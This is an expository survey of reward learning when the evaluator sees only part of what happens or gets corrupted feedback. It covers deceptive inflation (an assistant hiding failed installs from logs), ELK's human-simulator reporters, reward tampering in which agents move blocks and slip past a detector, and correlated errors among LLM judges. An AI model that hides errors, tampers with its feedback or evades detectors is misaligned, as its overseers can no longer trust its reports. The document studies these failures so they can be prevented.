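Suppose the owner of the flat comes home and looks at the kitchen floor. The robot may have cleaned it, swept the dirt under the rug or done nothing. If the floor looks clean, the owner thinks there is an 80% chance that the robot cleaned it and a 20% chance that the dirt is under the rug. These beliefs form the matrix B:

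| | Cleaned | Swept under the rug | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor looks clean | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Floor looks dirty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the true returns of the three histories are 1, −1 and 0, a floor that looks clean is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 to the owner, and one that looks dirty is worth 0.

Standard training assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it gives each history the value that the evaluator assigned to the observation. Cleaning and sweeping the dirt under the rug both get 0.6. A robot trained on these values has no reason to clean rather than hide the dirt. If cleaning sometimes leaves a visible stain and hiding the dirt never does, the robot will hide it.

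More comparisons would only measure the 0.6 more precisely. The error would disappear on average if the owner knew the robot's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, because they would then know how often the robot hides dirt. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

In one example, an AI assistant installs the drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. The evaluator sees only the log. The assistant can install CUDA normally or add an instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way, but a failed one doesn't appear if the assistant has added the instruction.

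Installing the drivers and stopping has a return of 1. If the assistant also tries to install CUDA, the return is 11 if it succeeds, −4 if it fails visibly and −5 if it hides the failure. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the assistant stopped or that it hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, the expected return given this log is (1 − 5)/2 = −2. When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the assistant's options compare as follows.

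| After installing the drivers | True expected return | Return learned by standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard training therefore produces an assistant that hides errors, and the evaluator overestimates its return by 1.5 on average. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which means that the learned policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does and makes the evaluator overestimate its return by more on average. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

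The opposite mistake occurs when the evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. But the evaluator is 90% sure that a log without any mention of CUDA hides a failure, so it estimates the return from stopping at −4.4. It correctly estimates the expected return from a normal attempt at −2.5, so standard training leads the assistant to make the attempt, even though it will probably fail and the only benefit is that the evaluator can see what the assistant did.

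In *overjustification*, a policy leads the evaluator to underestimate its return by less, but the policy earns less true return. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They proved that when each state always produces the same observation, any worse policy that standard training chooses over an optimal one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

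### What remains unknown when the beliefs are known

Standard training fails partly because it misinterprets the feedback. Suppose instead that the learner knows the matrix B and the evaluator's reliability exactly, and has unlimited comparisons. As under full observation, the comparisons determine, up to a constant, the values being compared, which here are BG.

Now let G̃ be another return function that would lead to the same feedback. Then BG̃ = BG + c for some constant c. Each row of B adds up to 1, so adding c to every return also adds c to every expected return. It follows that

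B(G̃ − G − c) = 0.

The *kernel* of B, written ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that B turns into zero. Such a change raises the returns of some histories and lowers those of others, but the evaluator's expected return stays the same for every observation. In the kitchen, a change of x for cleaning, y for sweeping and z for doing nothing is in the kernel if 0.8x + 0.2y = 0 and z = 0. One example is x = −0.5, y = 2 and z = 0.

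Applying this change to the true returns of 1, −1 and 0 gives 0.5, 1 and 0. A floor that looks clean is still worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the owner gives the same feedback. But sweeping dirt under the rug now has the highest return. The robot could learn this return function even if it knew the owner's beliefs perfectly.

The kernel can make the problem look larger than it is, because the returns of different histories are connected. If the return is the sum of the rewards of the states in a history, changing the reward of one state changes the return of every history that includes it. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward function into a return function by adding up these rewards, with discounting if necessary. The *image* of Γ, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some reward function can produce. In the one-step kitchen example, each history is a single state, so the image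 contains every return function.

Both G and G̃ must come from reward functions, and so can a constant, by giving every state the same reward. The remaining difference between them is therefore in the image as well as the kernel. This gives the main theorem of Lang and colleagues: the return functions that fit the feedback are exactly those of the form

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ.

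They call this intersection the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the return function up to a constant, as comparisons under full observation do. Otherwise, the learner may not know which policy is best even in the environment where it collected the feedback, a problem that potential shaping doesn't cause.

An evaluator's comparisons can determine the return function even when the evaluator has an imperfect view. Lang and colleagues proved this for an evaluator who sees a noisy version of each state and updates by Bayes' rule from a prior that rules out no history, provided the noise can be undone mathematically once its probabilities are known. The result holds even if the learner does not know which noisy observations the evaluator saw.

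### Two installation tasks

In the CUDA task, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant told the computer to discard errors. This ambiguity is dangerous because the evaluator's feedback reveals only the average return of the two possible histories, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is.

If the evaluator thinks a normal success and a success with the error-hiding instruction are equally likely, the average of their returns is 11. Both true returns are 11, but returns of 1 for the normal success and 21 for the one with the error-hiding instruction would give the same average. With a 50% chance of success, a learner that inferred those returns would calculate an expected return of 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 from hiding errors and −1.5 from installing normally. The 21 could also be any larger number, as long as the other return fell by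 the same amount.

Another task looks just as difficult but has no ambiguity. The assistant installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log shows NumPy only if its installation fails, so the log looks the same whether NumPy installed successfully or the assistant stopped after Python. A "verbose" setting also shows successes, but the evaluator dislikes the long log.

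The kernel of B is not zero here either. If stopping became more valuable and silent success less valuable by the right amounts, the evaluator would give the same feedback. But no reward function can make this change alone, because the value of stopping after Python follows from three histories that the evaluator sees clearly:

G(Python, then stop) = G(Python, then NumPy fails) + G(do nothing) − G(NumPy fails without Python).

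All four histories have the same length, and the states on the two sides match after cancellation. Once the learner calculates the value of stopping, it can work out the value of a silent success. Suppose the evaluator assigns a 10% probability to a silent success after seeing a log that mentions only Python, and that log is worth 0.5 more than stopping. Then a silent success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 more than stopping.

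Lang and colleagues tried both tasks with a simulated evaluator. They gave the learner the evaluator's beliefs and exact choice probabilities. The table shows what the assistant did after installing the drivers or Python.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief when the log is silent | Standard training | Training that models the beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install normally |
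| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install normally | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Stop | Install by default | Install by default |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Install verbosely | Install by default | Install by default |

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four settings, while standard training never did. However, Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the CUDA task to luck, because the ambiguity remained, so only the two NumPy results follow from the theory. The learner also had much more information than it would have in practice, and the tasks had only a few possible histories.

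If the return function is still ambiguous after modelling the evaluators' beliefs, the resulting policy can be worse than one from standard training. Lang and colleagues constructed an example in which this happens for some of the return functions that fit the feedback.

### Slightly wrong beliefs

In reality, a learner can only estimate what the evaluator believes. If the ambiguity is zero, small mistakes in this estimate do limited damage. Suppose the assumed belief matrix differs from B by at most ρ, for a sufficiently small ρ, and the learner chooses the return function that fits the feedback most closely. Lang and colleagues proved that

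‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q,

where the double bars measure the size of a return function or an error and Q depends on B and Γ but not on ρ. Halving the error in the beliefs therefore halves the bound. They also derived a bound on the regret of the resulting policy.

There is no such guarantee for learning from demonstrations with a slightly wrong discount factor. But Q can be large if some change to the returns would barely affect the feedback.

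In the NumPy task, for example, a silent success is worth 5 more than stopping. If the evaluator gives it a probability of 10% and the learner assumes 11%, the learner will estimate its extra value as 0.5/0.11, or about 4.5. If the evaluator gives it a probability of 1% and the learner assumes 2%, which is also off by one percentage point, the estimate will be only 0.05/0.02 = 2.5.

### Beliefs about features

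Nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a complex system, and different evaluators may hold different beliefs. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw. The true return of a history is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values that feature. The evaluator estimates this return using the same values but the strengths the features seem to have.

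They illustrate this with a child, Alice, who rates four stories. The learner knows how strongly each feature appears to her in each story, but not how much she values it.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Three times B's rating minus D's rating gives −1, the value she places on a moral lesson. The other ratings then give her values for rule-breaking (−2), a non-linear plot (2) and scariness (1). Four ratings are enough to predict her rating of any story that these features describe.

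A *complete* belief model leaves no ambiguity in the return function. A model is complete if the features of every possible history are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator perceives in the observations. The evaluator can be wrong about some observations, but must sometimes notice any bad feature that can occur.

Suppose someone rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Since they never notice a flaw, their ratings are consistent with any value for flaws, including a positive one. If they also rate a piece of code with a flaw they do notice, the learner can work out how much they dislike it and apply that value to the missed flaw, provided it knows the rater missed it.

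Assumptions about a person's values can also replace some of their feedback. For example, if we assume that Alice values scariness and moral lessons by equal and opposite amounts, the learner doesn't need her rating of story C.

A learner may not know the evaluator's features either. Lang and Forré say that one belief model *covers* another if it can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the other can. They proved that a learner using any complete model that covers the evaluator's true model will recover the right return function from the feedback, even if the two models use quite different features.

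A richer model is more likely to cover the true one but less likely to be complete, because a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. In one example, a hand moves around a 2 × 2 grid to press a button while a person watches from below and cannot see how high up the hand and button are. The person cares only whether the hand is on the button, beside it or diagonal to it. A model that distinguishes all 16 arrangements of hand and button covers the person's model but leaves ambiguity, because pressing could be good in one arrangement and equally bad in its mirror image. If the learner also assumes that rotating or reflecting the scene does not affect the reward, the ambiguity disappears.

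The theorem also allows a trivial model with a single feature, "goodness". This model covers the truth and is complete, but writing it down requires already knowing the true return function, so belief models are useful only if they are easier to find than the return function.

Lang and Forré suggest building one from the numbers inside a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose AI model. Developers would run the model on what the evaluator saw and train a linear formula to predict the evaluator's feedback from the resulting internal numbers. They would then apply the same formula to the internal numbers the model produces from the full history.

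The formula works only if the foundation model's numbers for an observation represent what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator cannot see some information, hiding it from the model too may be enough. Representing the evaluator's beliefs is harder when the evaluator sees something but does not understand it, as when a programmer overlooks a visible flaw. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

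They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they did not test it. A model can imitate a person's answers without its internal numbers matching the person's beliefs. Earlier studies found that these numbers can sometimes reveal whether a statement is true even when the model outputs the opposite. A formula trained on them could therefore indicate that the evaluator noticed a flaw that only the model had detected. Learning from comparisons instead of ratings would add another problem, because comparisons leave a constant undetermined, and that constant might distort the returns of full histories.

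### Two reporters that agree on every checked answer

Another approach is to ask the AI system what happened. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* to show that training a system to answer honestly runs into a similar ambiguity.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries it out. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the outcome looks good. The system searches for plans they would approve, and it might find one in which the diamond disappears but someone has tampered with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict that video correctly.

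The developers therefore train a *reporter* to use the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on plans simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly about complicated ones. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and expresses it in human terms.
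- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

On the simple plans, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. They disagree only when the tampering is too sophisticated for people to detect, which is when an honest answer matters most. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator will score higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

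One response is to collect harder examples, in which a trusted person secretly tampers with the vault and records what really happened. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get these wrong, but a reporter could instead simulate an observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. AI assistants could teach people about more kinds of tampering, but a reporter could then simulate these better-informed people. It would still be wrong about tampering that relied on knowledge they lacked.

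Christiano and colleagues also considered searching for the changes to people's understanding of the world that would most improve their predictions. In the worst case, the resulting picture of the world might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond, so people could not use it to tell whether the diamond was safe.

They also looked for ways to make training favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data. The direct translator might be more natural to learn, since the predictor already represents what is happening. They concluded that the methods they examined were insufficient, but they required a method to work in every case they could imagine. Their counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is.

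Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the thought experiment into a theorem. In one of their examples, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers see the same reports but have no measurements of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun was shining. They can reward the system only for answers that their own evaluation accepts.

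Friedl and colleagues proved that a feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. A system that predicts the evaluation can score as well on the training objective as an honest one, so selecting for performance alone does not favour honesty. The theorem does not establish how often training would go wrong, and it does not cover strategies that use information about the system's internal workings.

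The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of responses to the 2021 report, describes a proposal that uses information in the predictor. The proposal compares pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, one in which the diamond is safe and another in which a thief has taken it. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. This would penalise a pure human simulator, but a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant difference between the worlds.

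Other researchers have looked for the truth directly in a model's internal calculations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple linear formulas applied to the models' internal numbers, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. This is evidence that a model can represent the truth separately from its output. But the researchers could check which formulas worked because they had planted the errors and knew the right answers. Developers would not have those answers for tampering that nobody can detect.

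The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, has since also begun studying the internal structure of models. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the center says it hopes to monitor training and detect this structure as it forms. Christiano returned to lead the center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says developers will probably train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed at their tasks, or to appear to succeed.

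## Trusted observations and cross-checks

In the ten-room house that illustrated Theorem 16, at least eight of the ten sensors worked, but the robot could not find out which. Everitt and colleagues also proved that a robot can recover the whole true reward function if it can observe each room from a trustworthy place, or from enough different places that the reliable ones outnumber the faulty ones.

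### Safe states and the limit on corruption

As in Theorem 16, the readings in safe states are certainly correct, and at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. A safe state might be one with the robot back in the lab, where engineers have made virtually certain that its sensors work. The learner knows q and which states are safe, but not which risky states are corrupt or how large the errors are.

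If there are no safe states and q equals the number of states, this assumption excludes nothing and the No Free Lunch theorem applies. If q is 0, every reading is correct. Designers have to justify an assumption between these two extremes.

Everitt and colleagues limit q, which allows errors of any size as long as they occur in few places. They decided against assuming that every reading is close to the true reward, because their own examples, such as the shower and the boat race, violate that assumption.

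Theorem 16 showed that with an ordinary reward signal, neither safe states nor a limit on q helps much. If a corrupt room shows a high reward for itself, readings from other rooms cannot contradict it.

### Observing one room from another

The robot could learn more if it could find out about the bathroom while in the kitchen, perhaps by asking the owner. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. At each step, a learner in state s receives the name of a randomly chosen state s′ and an observed reward for it, R̂_s(s′), which is blank if s provides no information about s′. An ordinary reward signal is the special case where the reward is blank unless s′ = s.

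Corruption now depends on where the learner is, not on which state it is learning about. A sound state gives either the true reward or a blank for every state s′, while a corrupt state can give wrong rewards for any of them. In the flat, the short circuit in the shower might garble everything the robot hears there about either room, but it would not affect what it hears in the kitchen.

For example, suppose each room's true reward is 0 or 1 and at most one room is corrupt (q = 1). There are four possible reward functions to start with. The last column of the table lists the ones that remain possible, with the bathroom's reward first.

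| Feedback | Observed from the bathroom | Observed from the kitchen | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Bathroom 0 | Kitchen 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | Bathroom 0, kitchen 1 | Bathroom 0, kitchen 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, both readings may be right. Alternatively, the bathroom may be corrupt and both rooms worth 1, or the kitchen may be corrupt and both rooms worth 0. The robot can rule out only the case where the bathroom is worth 1 and the kitchen is worth 0, because then both rooms would be corrupt.

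With decoupled feedback, the robot receives the same two values in each room. If either value were wrong, both rooms would be corrupt. At most one room is corrupt, so both values must be right.

### The condition for recovering the reward

Theorem 19 extends this reasoning to larger environments. It assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other. The learner can then recover the whole true reward function if, for every state s′, it can observe the reward of s′ from

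- at least one safe state, or
- more than 2q states.

The proof first supposes that the learner has all the reports. The learner knows which states are safe, and reports from those states are correct. At most q of the reports on s′ are wrong, so if more than 2q states report on s′, at least q + 1 of the reports are right. The right reports all equal Ṙ(s′), so the true reward wins a majority vote.

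The learner can collect the reports in finite expected time. Let D be the largest expected number of steps between any two states, using the quickest policy for each pair. This policy reaches its destination within 2D steps with probability at least 1/2, since otherwise the expected number of steps would exceed D. A learner that chooses among |A| actions uniformly at random follows the policy for 2D steps with probability at least 1/|A|^(2D). In each block of 2D steps, it therefore reaches any given state with probability at least 1/(2|A|^(2D)), so the expected time to reach that state is at most 4D|A|^(2D) steps.

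Once there, it receives a report on a given s′ with probability 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. This makes the expected wait for a particular report up to |S| times longer, and there are |S|² possible reports. Adding up the waits gives an upper limit of

4D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³ steps.

For the flat, with two rooms, two actions and D = 1, the limit is 128 steps. A robot that chooses each action by coin toss would need about 8 steps on average, but the proof requires only that the number is finite.

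In the ten-room house, q is 2, so observing each room from five places would be enough. If the robot received reports in every room about all the others, it would learn in rooms 2 to 9 that room 10 is worth 0.1 and room 1 is worth 1, and the reports from these eight rooms would outnumber any false ones from the two faulty rooms.

### When fewer reports are enough

The condition in Theorem 19 is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-room example, neither room is safe, and the robot observes each reward from only two rooms, which is not more than 2q = 2. It can still identify the reward function because the reports agree.

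If at most q states are corrupt, q + 1 matching reports establish a state's reward, because at least one of them comes from a sound state. A learner with more than 2q reports is certain to find q + 1 that match. With 2q or fewer, it might not. Suppose the robot hears (0, 1) in the bathroom but (1, 0) in the kitchen. One of the rooms must be corrupt, but the robot cannot tell which, so two reward functions remain possible.

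Everitt and colleagues add that a learner could work out which states are corrupt and exclude them. Suppose the flat also has a hall and a balcony, and q is still 1. The robot hears in the hall and the kitchen that the kitchen is worth 1, but hears in the bathroom that the kitchen is worth 0. The bathroom must be the one corrupt room, so the robot can trust every report it gets in the other rooms, including one about the balcony that is available only in the hall.

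### Acting on the recovered reward

Theorem 20 concerns the CR agent, which maximises expected true reward. Under the conditions of Theorem 19, its average regret per step tends to zero:

(1/t) Reg(ℳ, π_CR, s₀, t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Without decoupled feedback, the same agent could have nearly the worst possible regret.

The proof compares the CR agent with a simpler policy that explores at random until it has identified the reward function, then switches to UCRL2, an existing algorithm for learning how an environment works. The simpler policy's total regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of steps. If the CR agent's regret grew in proportion to time in some possible world, its expected regret would eventually exceed the simpler policy's, because the agent gives every world in the class a positive probability. This is impossible, since no policy has a lower expected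 regret than the CR agent.

### Which sources of feedback qualify

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to four kinds of feedback.

| Source | What the learner can find out about | Can it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The current state | Only if there is no corruption |
| A person's actions | States within a few steps of the current one | Often not |
| Stories about what people value | Any state that a story can describe | Yes, if stories are available in more than 2q states |
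| Careful evaluations by a supervisor | Any state the supervisor is asked about | Yes, if the supervisor gives them in a safe state |

The second row shows why the robot with the unreliable camera could not learn what its owner wanted. The owner's buttons worked only when the robot was in the bathroom, so the robot could not check what it saw there from anywhere else.

Combining sources makes the condition easier to meet. Everitt and colleagues point out that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements. Similarly, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

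Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption suits faulty sensors better than mistaken people. A short circuit in the shower affects only what the robot perceives there. But an owner who does not know about the dirt under the rug will say the floor is clean wherever the robot asks, even in the lab.

### Errors that every source shares

If every state may be corrupt, the earlier impossibility result holds even with decoupled feedback. Suppose the robot is told in both rooms that the bathroom is worth 0 and the kitchen 1. The reports may be correct, or both rooms may reverse every value. A hundred more rooms giving the same report would not help, because they might reverse the values too.

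Only the limit q rules out this possibility, and we can't tell from the reports whether that limit is right. The right limit depends on how errors arise. If a hundred cameras run the same software, a single bug can corrupt all of them, so q should be 100.

Language models that judge other models' answers can make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time.

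A larger panel has the same problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 questions in three sets. The models may share these errors because the questions are hard rather than because the models have a common flaw, but a majority vote gives the wrong answer in either case.

Shared errors also affect a model that checks another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), looking for contradictions doesn't reveal shared errors that are consistent with one another.

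Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved a version of the impossibility result for judges who give numerical scores. If an answer has quality v and judge j makes an error e_j, the score is

v + e_j = (v + h) + (e_j − h)

for any number h, which may be different for each answer. If five judges all give an answer 7, its quality may be 7, or it may be 5 and all of them may have overrated it by 2. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they do not share.

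An outside reference, or *anchor*, can separate an answer's quality from errors the judges share, but it has to be accurate. If the anchor rates an answer 1 too low, every judge seems to have rated it 1 too high, so the anchor's random noise looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab proved that two anchors can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. An exact checking program and a separate judge would be a more convincing pair of anchors than two closely related language models.

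An anchor may also share the judges' bias. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how to measure this with at least two judges and two anchors, assuming that all their shared error comes from a single common factor. If a second bias affects every judge and anchor equally, the method counts it as quality. Sunkavalli tested the assumption on a panel of human raters and a panel of language models from six providers. It failed on both, so the method has not yet been validly applied to real data.

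A biased majority is enough to defeat cross-checking, even if not every evaluator shares the bias. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) considers evaluators who are honest about some subjects and biased about others. Suppose three evaluators recommend one action and two recommend another. The learner would see the same recommendations whether the three are honest and the two biased, or the reverse. Unless the learner can assume that most evaluators are honest on this subject, no method of combining their answers will show which action is better.

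Occasional checks against the truth, which Ghasemi and Crowley call audits, can help a learner overcome a biased majority of evaluators. Audits let the learner check its evaluators, just as a safe state lets it check its sensors. In Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation, two of the ten evaluators were honest, three reversed their ratings in half of all situations, and five approved of everything. Learning from the median rating worked even worse than ordinary learning from all the ratings. A learner that used audits to work out whom to trust, and when, overcame the bias. It needed to audit about 5% of its interactions, and it failed when it audited fewer than about 1%. Ghasemi and Crowley did not consider evaluators who can corrupt the audits.

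### Corrupt states that stand out from their neighbours

A learner with an ordinary reward signal can still cross-check its readings if it knows something about how true rewards vary from place to place. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* assumes that nearby states have similar true rewards. Given a distance d between states, no two true rewards may differ by more than that distance:

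|Ṙ(x) − Ṙ(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Two readings conflict if they break this rule. The method also assumes that corruption is "spiky". In one version, every corrupt state conflicts with more sound states than the total number of states, sound or corrupt, that any sound state conflicts with.

Suppose a corridor has five squares, each one unit from the next, with readings of 3, 4, 10, 6 and 7. The middle square conflicts with all the others, which don't conflict with one another. The algorithm starts with the square that has the most conflicts, so it marks the middle one as corrupt and sets it aside. No conflicts remain, so the algorithm stops. Under the two assumptions, it always finds all the corrupt states and no others.

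The sound readings also limit the corrupt square's true reward. The square is one unit from a square worth 4 and one unit from a square worth 6, so its true reward must be 5. Usually the neighbours allow a range of values, and the learner uses the lowest. If at least one optimal policy avoids all the corrupt states, the learner will find an optimal policy this way.

The paper tests the method on a grid of 25 squares where the true reward rises from 6 to 10 towards one corner. Two other corners show a reward of 11, but their true reward is only 6. An ordinary learner went to one of these and collected a true return of 48. The learner that looked for spikes collected 64, as much as one that saw the true rewards, although it needed nearly twice as many attempts to learn. It also collected 64 on a second grid where the best route had to cross a corrupt square, a case the guarantee does not cover.

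This approach doesn't need safe states, a known q or reports from other places, but someone has to supply the right distance. A place that is truly much better than its surroundings would look corrupt. The method would also miss errors that vary smoothly. If the corridor's true rewards are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 and the readings are 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, no two readings conflict, and the learner goes to the wrong end.

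### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

In the examples so far, the sensors were faulty before the robot arrived. An agent may also be able to interfere with its feedback through its own actions. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn from a person's approval of individual actions. The person considers an action's long-term consequences when scoring it, so the agent only tries to choose the action with the highest score at each step.

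Suppose a robot's owner scores cleaning the kitchen as 1 and pressing a certain button as 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the score the robot receives at that step. If the owner always rates the action the robot has just taken, the robot receives 1 for cleaning and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button.

In *decoupled approval*, the robot chooses one action to take and independently chooses one to ask about. It learns only from the score for the action it asked about. Suppose it tosses a coin for each choice. It presses the button half the time, which adds 5 on average to every score, whichever action it asks about. Cleaning then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5. The difference is still the true 1, so the robot learns to clean.

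More generally, let δ(s, k) be the person's approval of action k in state s. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds an amount c_s′ that depends on the state s′ the robot ends up in, but not on its question. In one version of their method, each score changes the policy π in proportion to the score times ∇log π(k|s), the direction that makes k more likely. Because the robot chooses its question independently of its action, the average change is

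E[δ(s, k)∇log π(k|s)] + E[c_s′] × E[∇log π(k|s)].

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must still add up to 1, so tampering does not affect the average change. In a second version, which learns a value for each action, the differences between the learned values provably converge to the true differences in approval.

The first version adjusts the policy directly. Both versions were tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks.

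| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward signal | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward signal with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| First version, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| First version, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Second version, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Second version, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
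| True reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from rewarding approval one step at a time, which removes the incentive to create opportunities for tampering later. These agents still tampered when they came across a block on their way to an apple. Decoupling reduced tampering further, in one case to 6%, the same rate as an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. The tampering detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

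Each result averages only two training runs, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about tampering too strong for many real situations. The assumption fails if an action raises the score specifically for questions about that action. For example, a robot might give a speech that persuades its owner to approve of speeches.

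*MONA* (2025) also combines a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer. The protection this gives depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. An overseer who predicts whether an action will be useful can reject a strange plan in advance, but one who waits for the outcome and rates the action by its final reward recreates ordinary reinforcement learning and may reward tampering without realising it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested learned approval and found that the agents did not pursue the task hard enough. It is not known whether they would improve or start exploiting the reward in longer training runs.

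### One verified record

Evidence that identifies the true reward helps only if the learner draws the right conclusion from it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models do this in a simple two-button game. In each round, one button earns a point and the other earns nothing, and a scorekeeper reports the result.

For four rounds, the reports are accurate and pressing button M earns a point. Then the reports reverse, so M seems to earn nothing and the other button, W, seems to earn a point. Either the rewards have swapped or the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result, and both explanations predict the same reports in every later round.

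A single *verified record* shows whether the scorekeeper is lying or the payouts have swapped. It gives the true result of one later round, such as "Round 5 - actual result: 0 points", beside what the scorekeeper reported. If the two match, the scorekeeper is honest and the payouts have swapped. One record is enough because, under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. Without that rule, the record would establish the true result of only that round.

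Nik Khah created 64 versions of the game and wrote each in four styles, from a terse log to a sports commentary. Each covered four situations, depending on whether the payouts had swapped and whether the scorekeeper was lying. The situations formed two pairs. The histories within each pair were identical, so the models could tell the two situations apart only by using the record. They answered with one of two letters to say whether the scorekeeper was honest. The table shows how often they were right when they had the record.

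| Situation after round 4 | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same payouts, honest scorekeeper | 84.4% | 61.7% | 74.2% |
| Swapped payouts, honest scorekeeper | 75.8% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Same payouts, lying scorekeeper | 93.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Swapped payouts, lying scorekeeper | 93.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models almost always identified a lying scorekeeper, but they often misclassified honest ones as lying. The 72B model made this mistake 38% of the time even when nothing had changed and the record matched the report. The models were not simply treating every reversed report as a lie, since that rule would have been right only half the time overall.

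Details unrelated to honesty affected the models' verdicts on honest scorekeepers. The Qwen models were 24 to 35 percentage points less accurate when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5. Llama's accuracy differed by 21 to 32 points depending on which letter stood for "honest". These two details coincided in the original design, so Nik Khah reran the test with the letters reversed to separate their effects. The experiment does not show why either detail mattered. Telling the models that swaps were about as common as lies did not help much.

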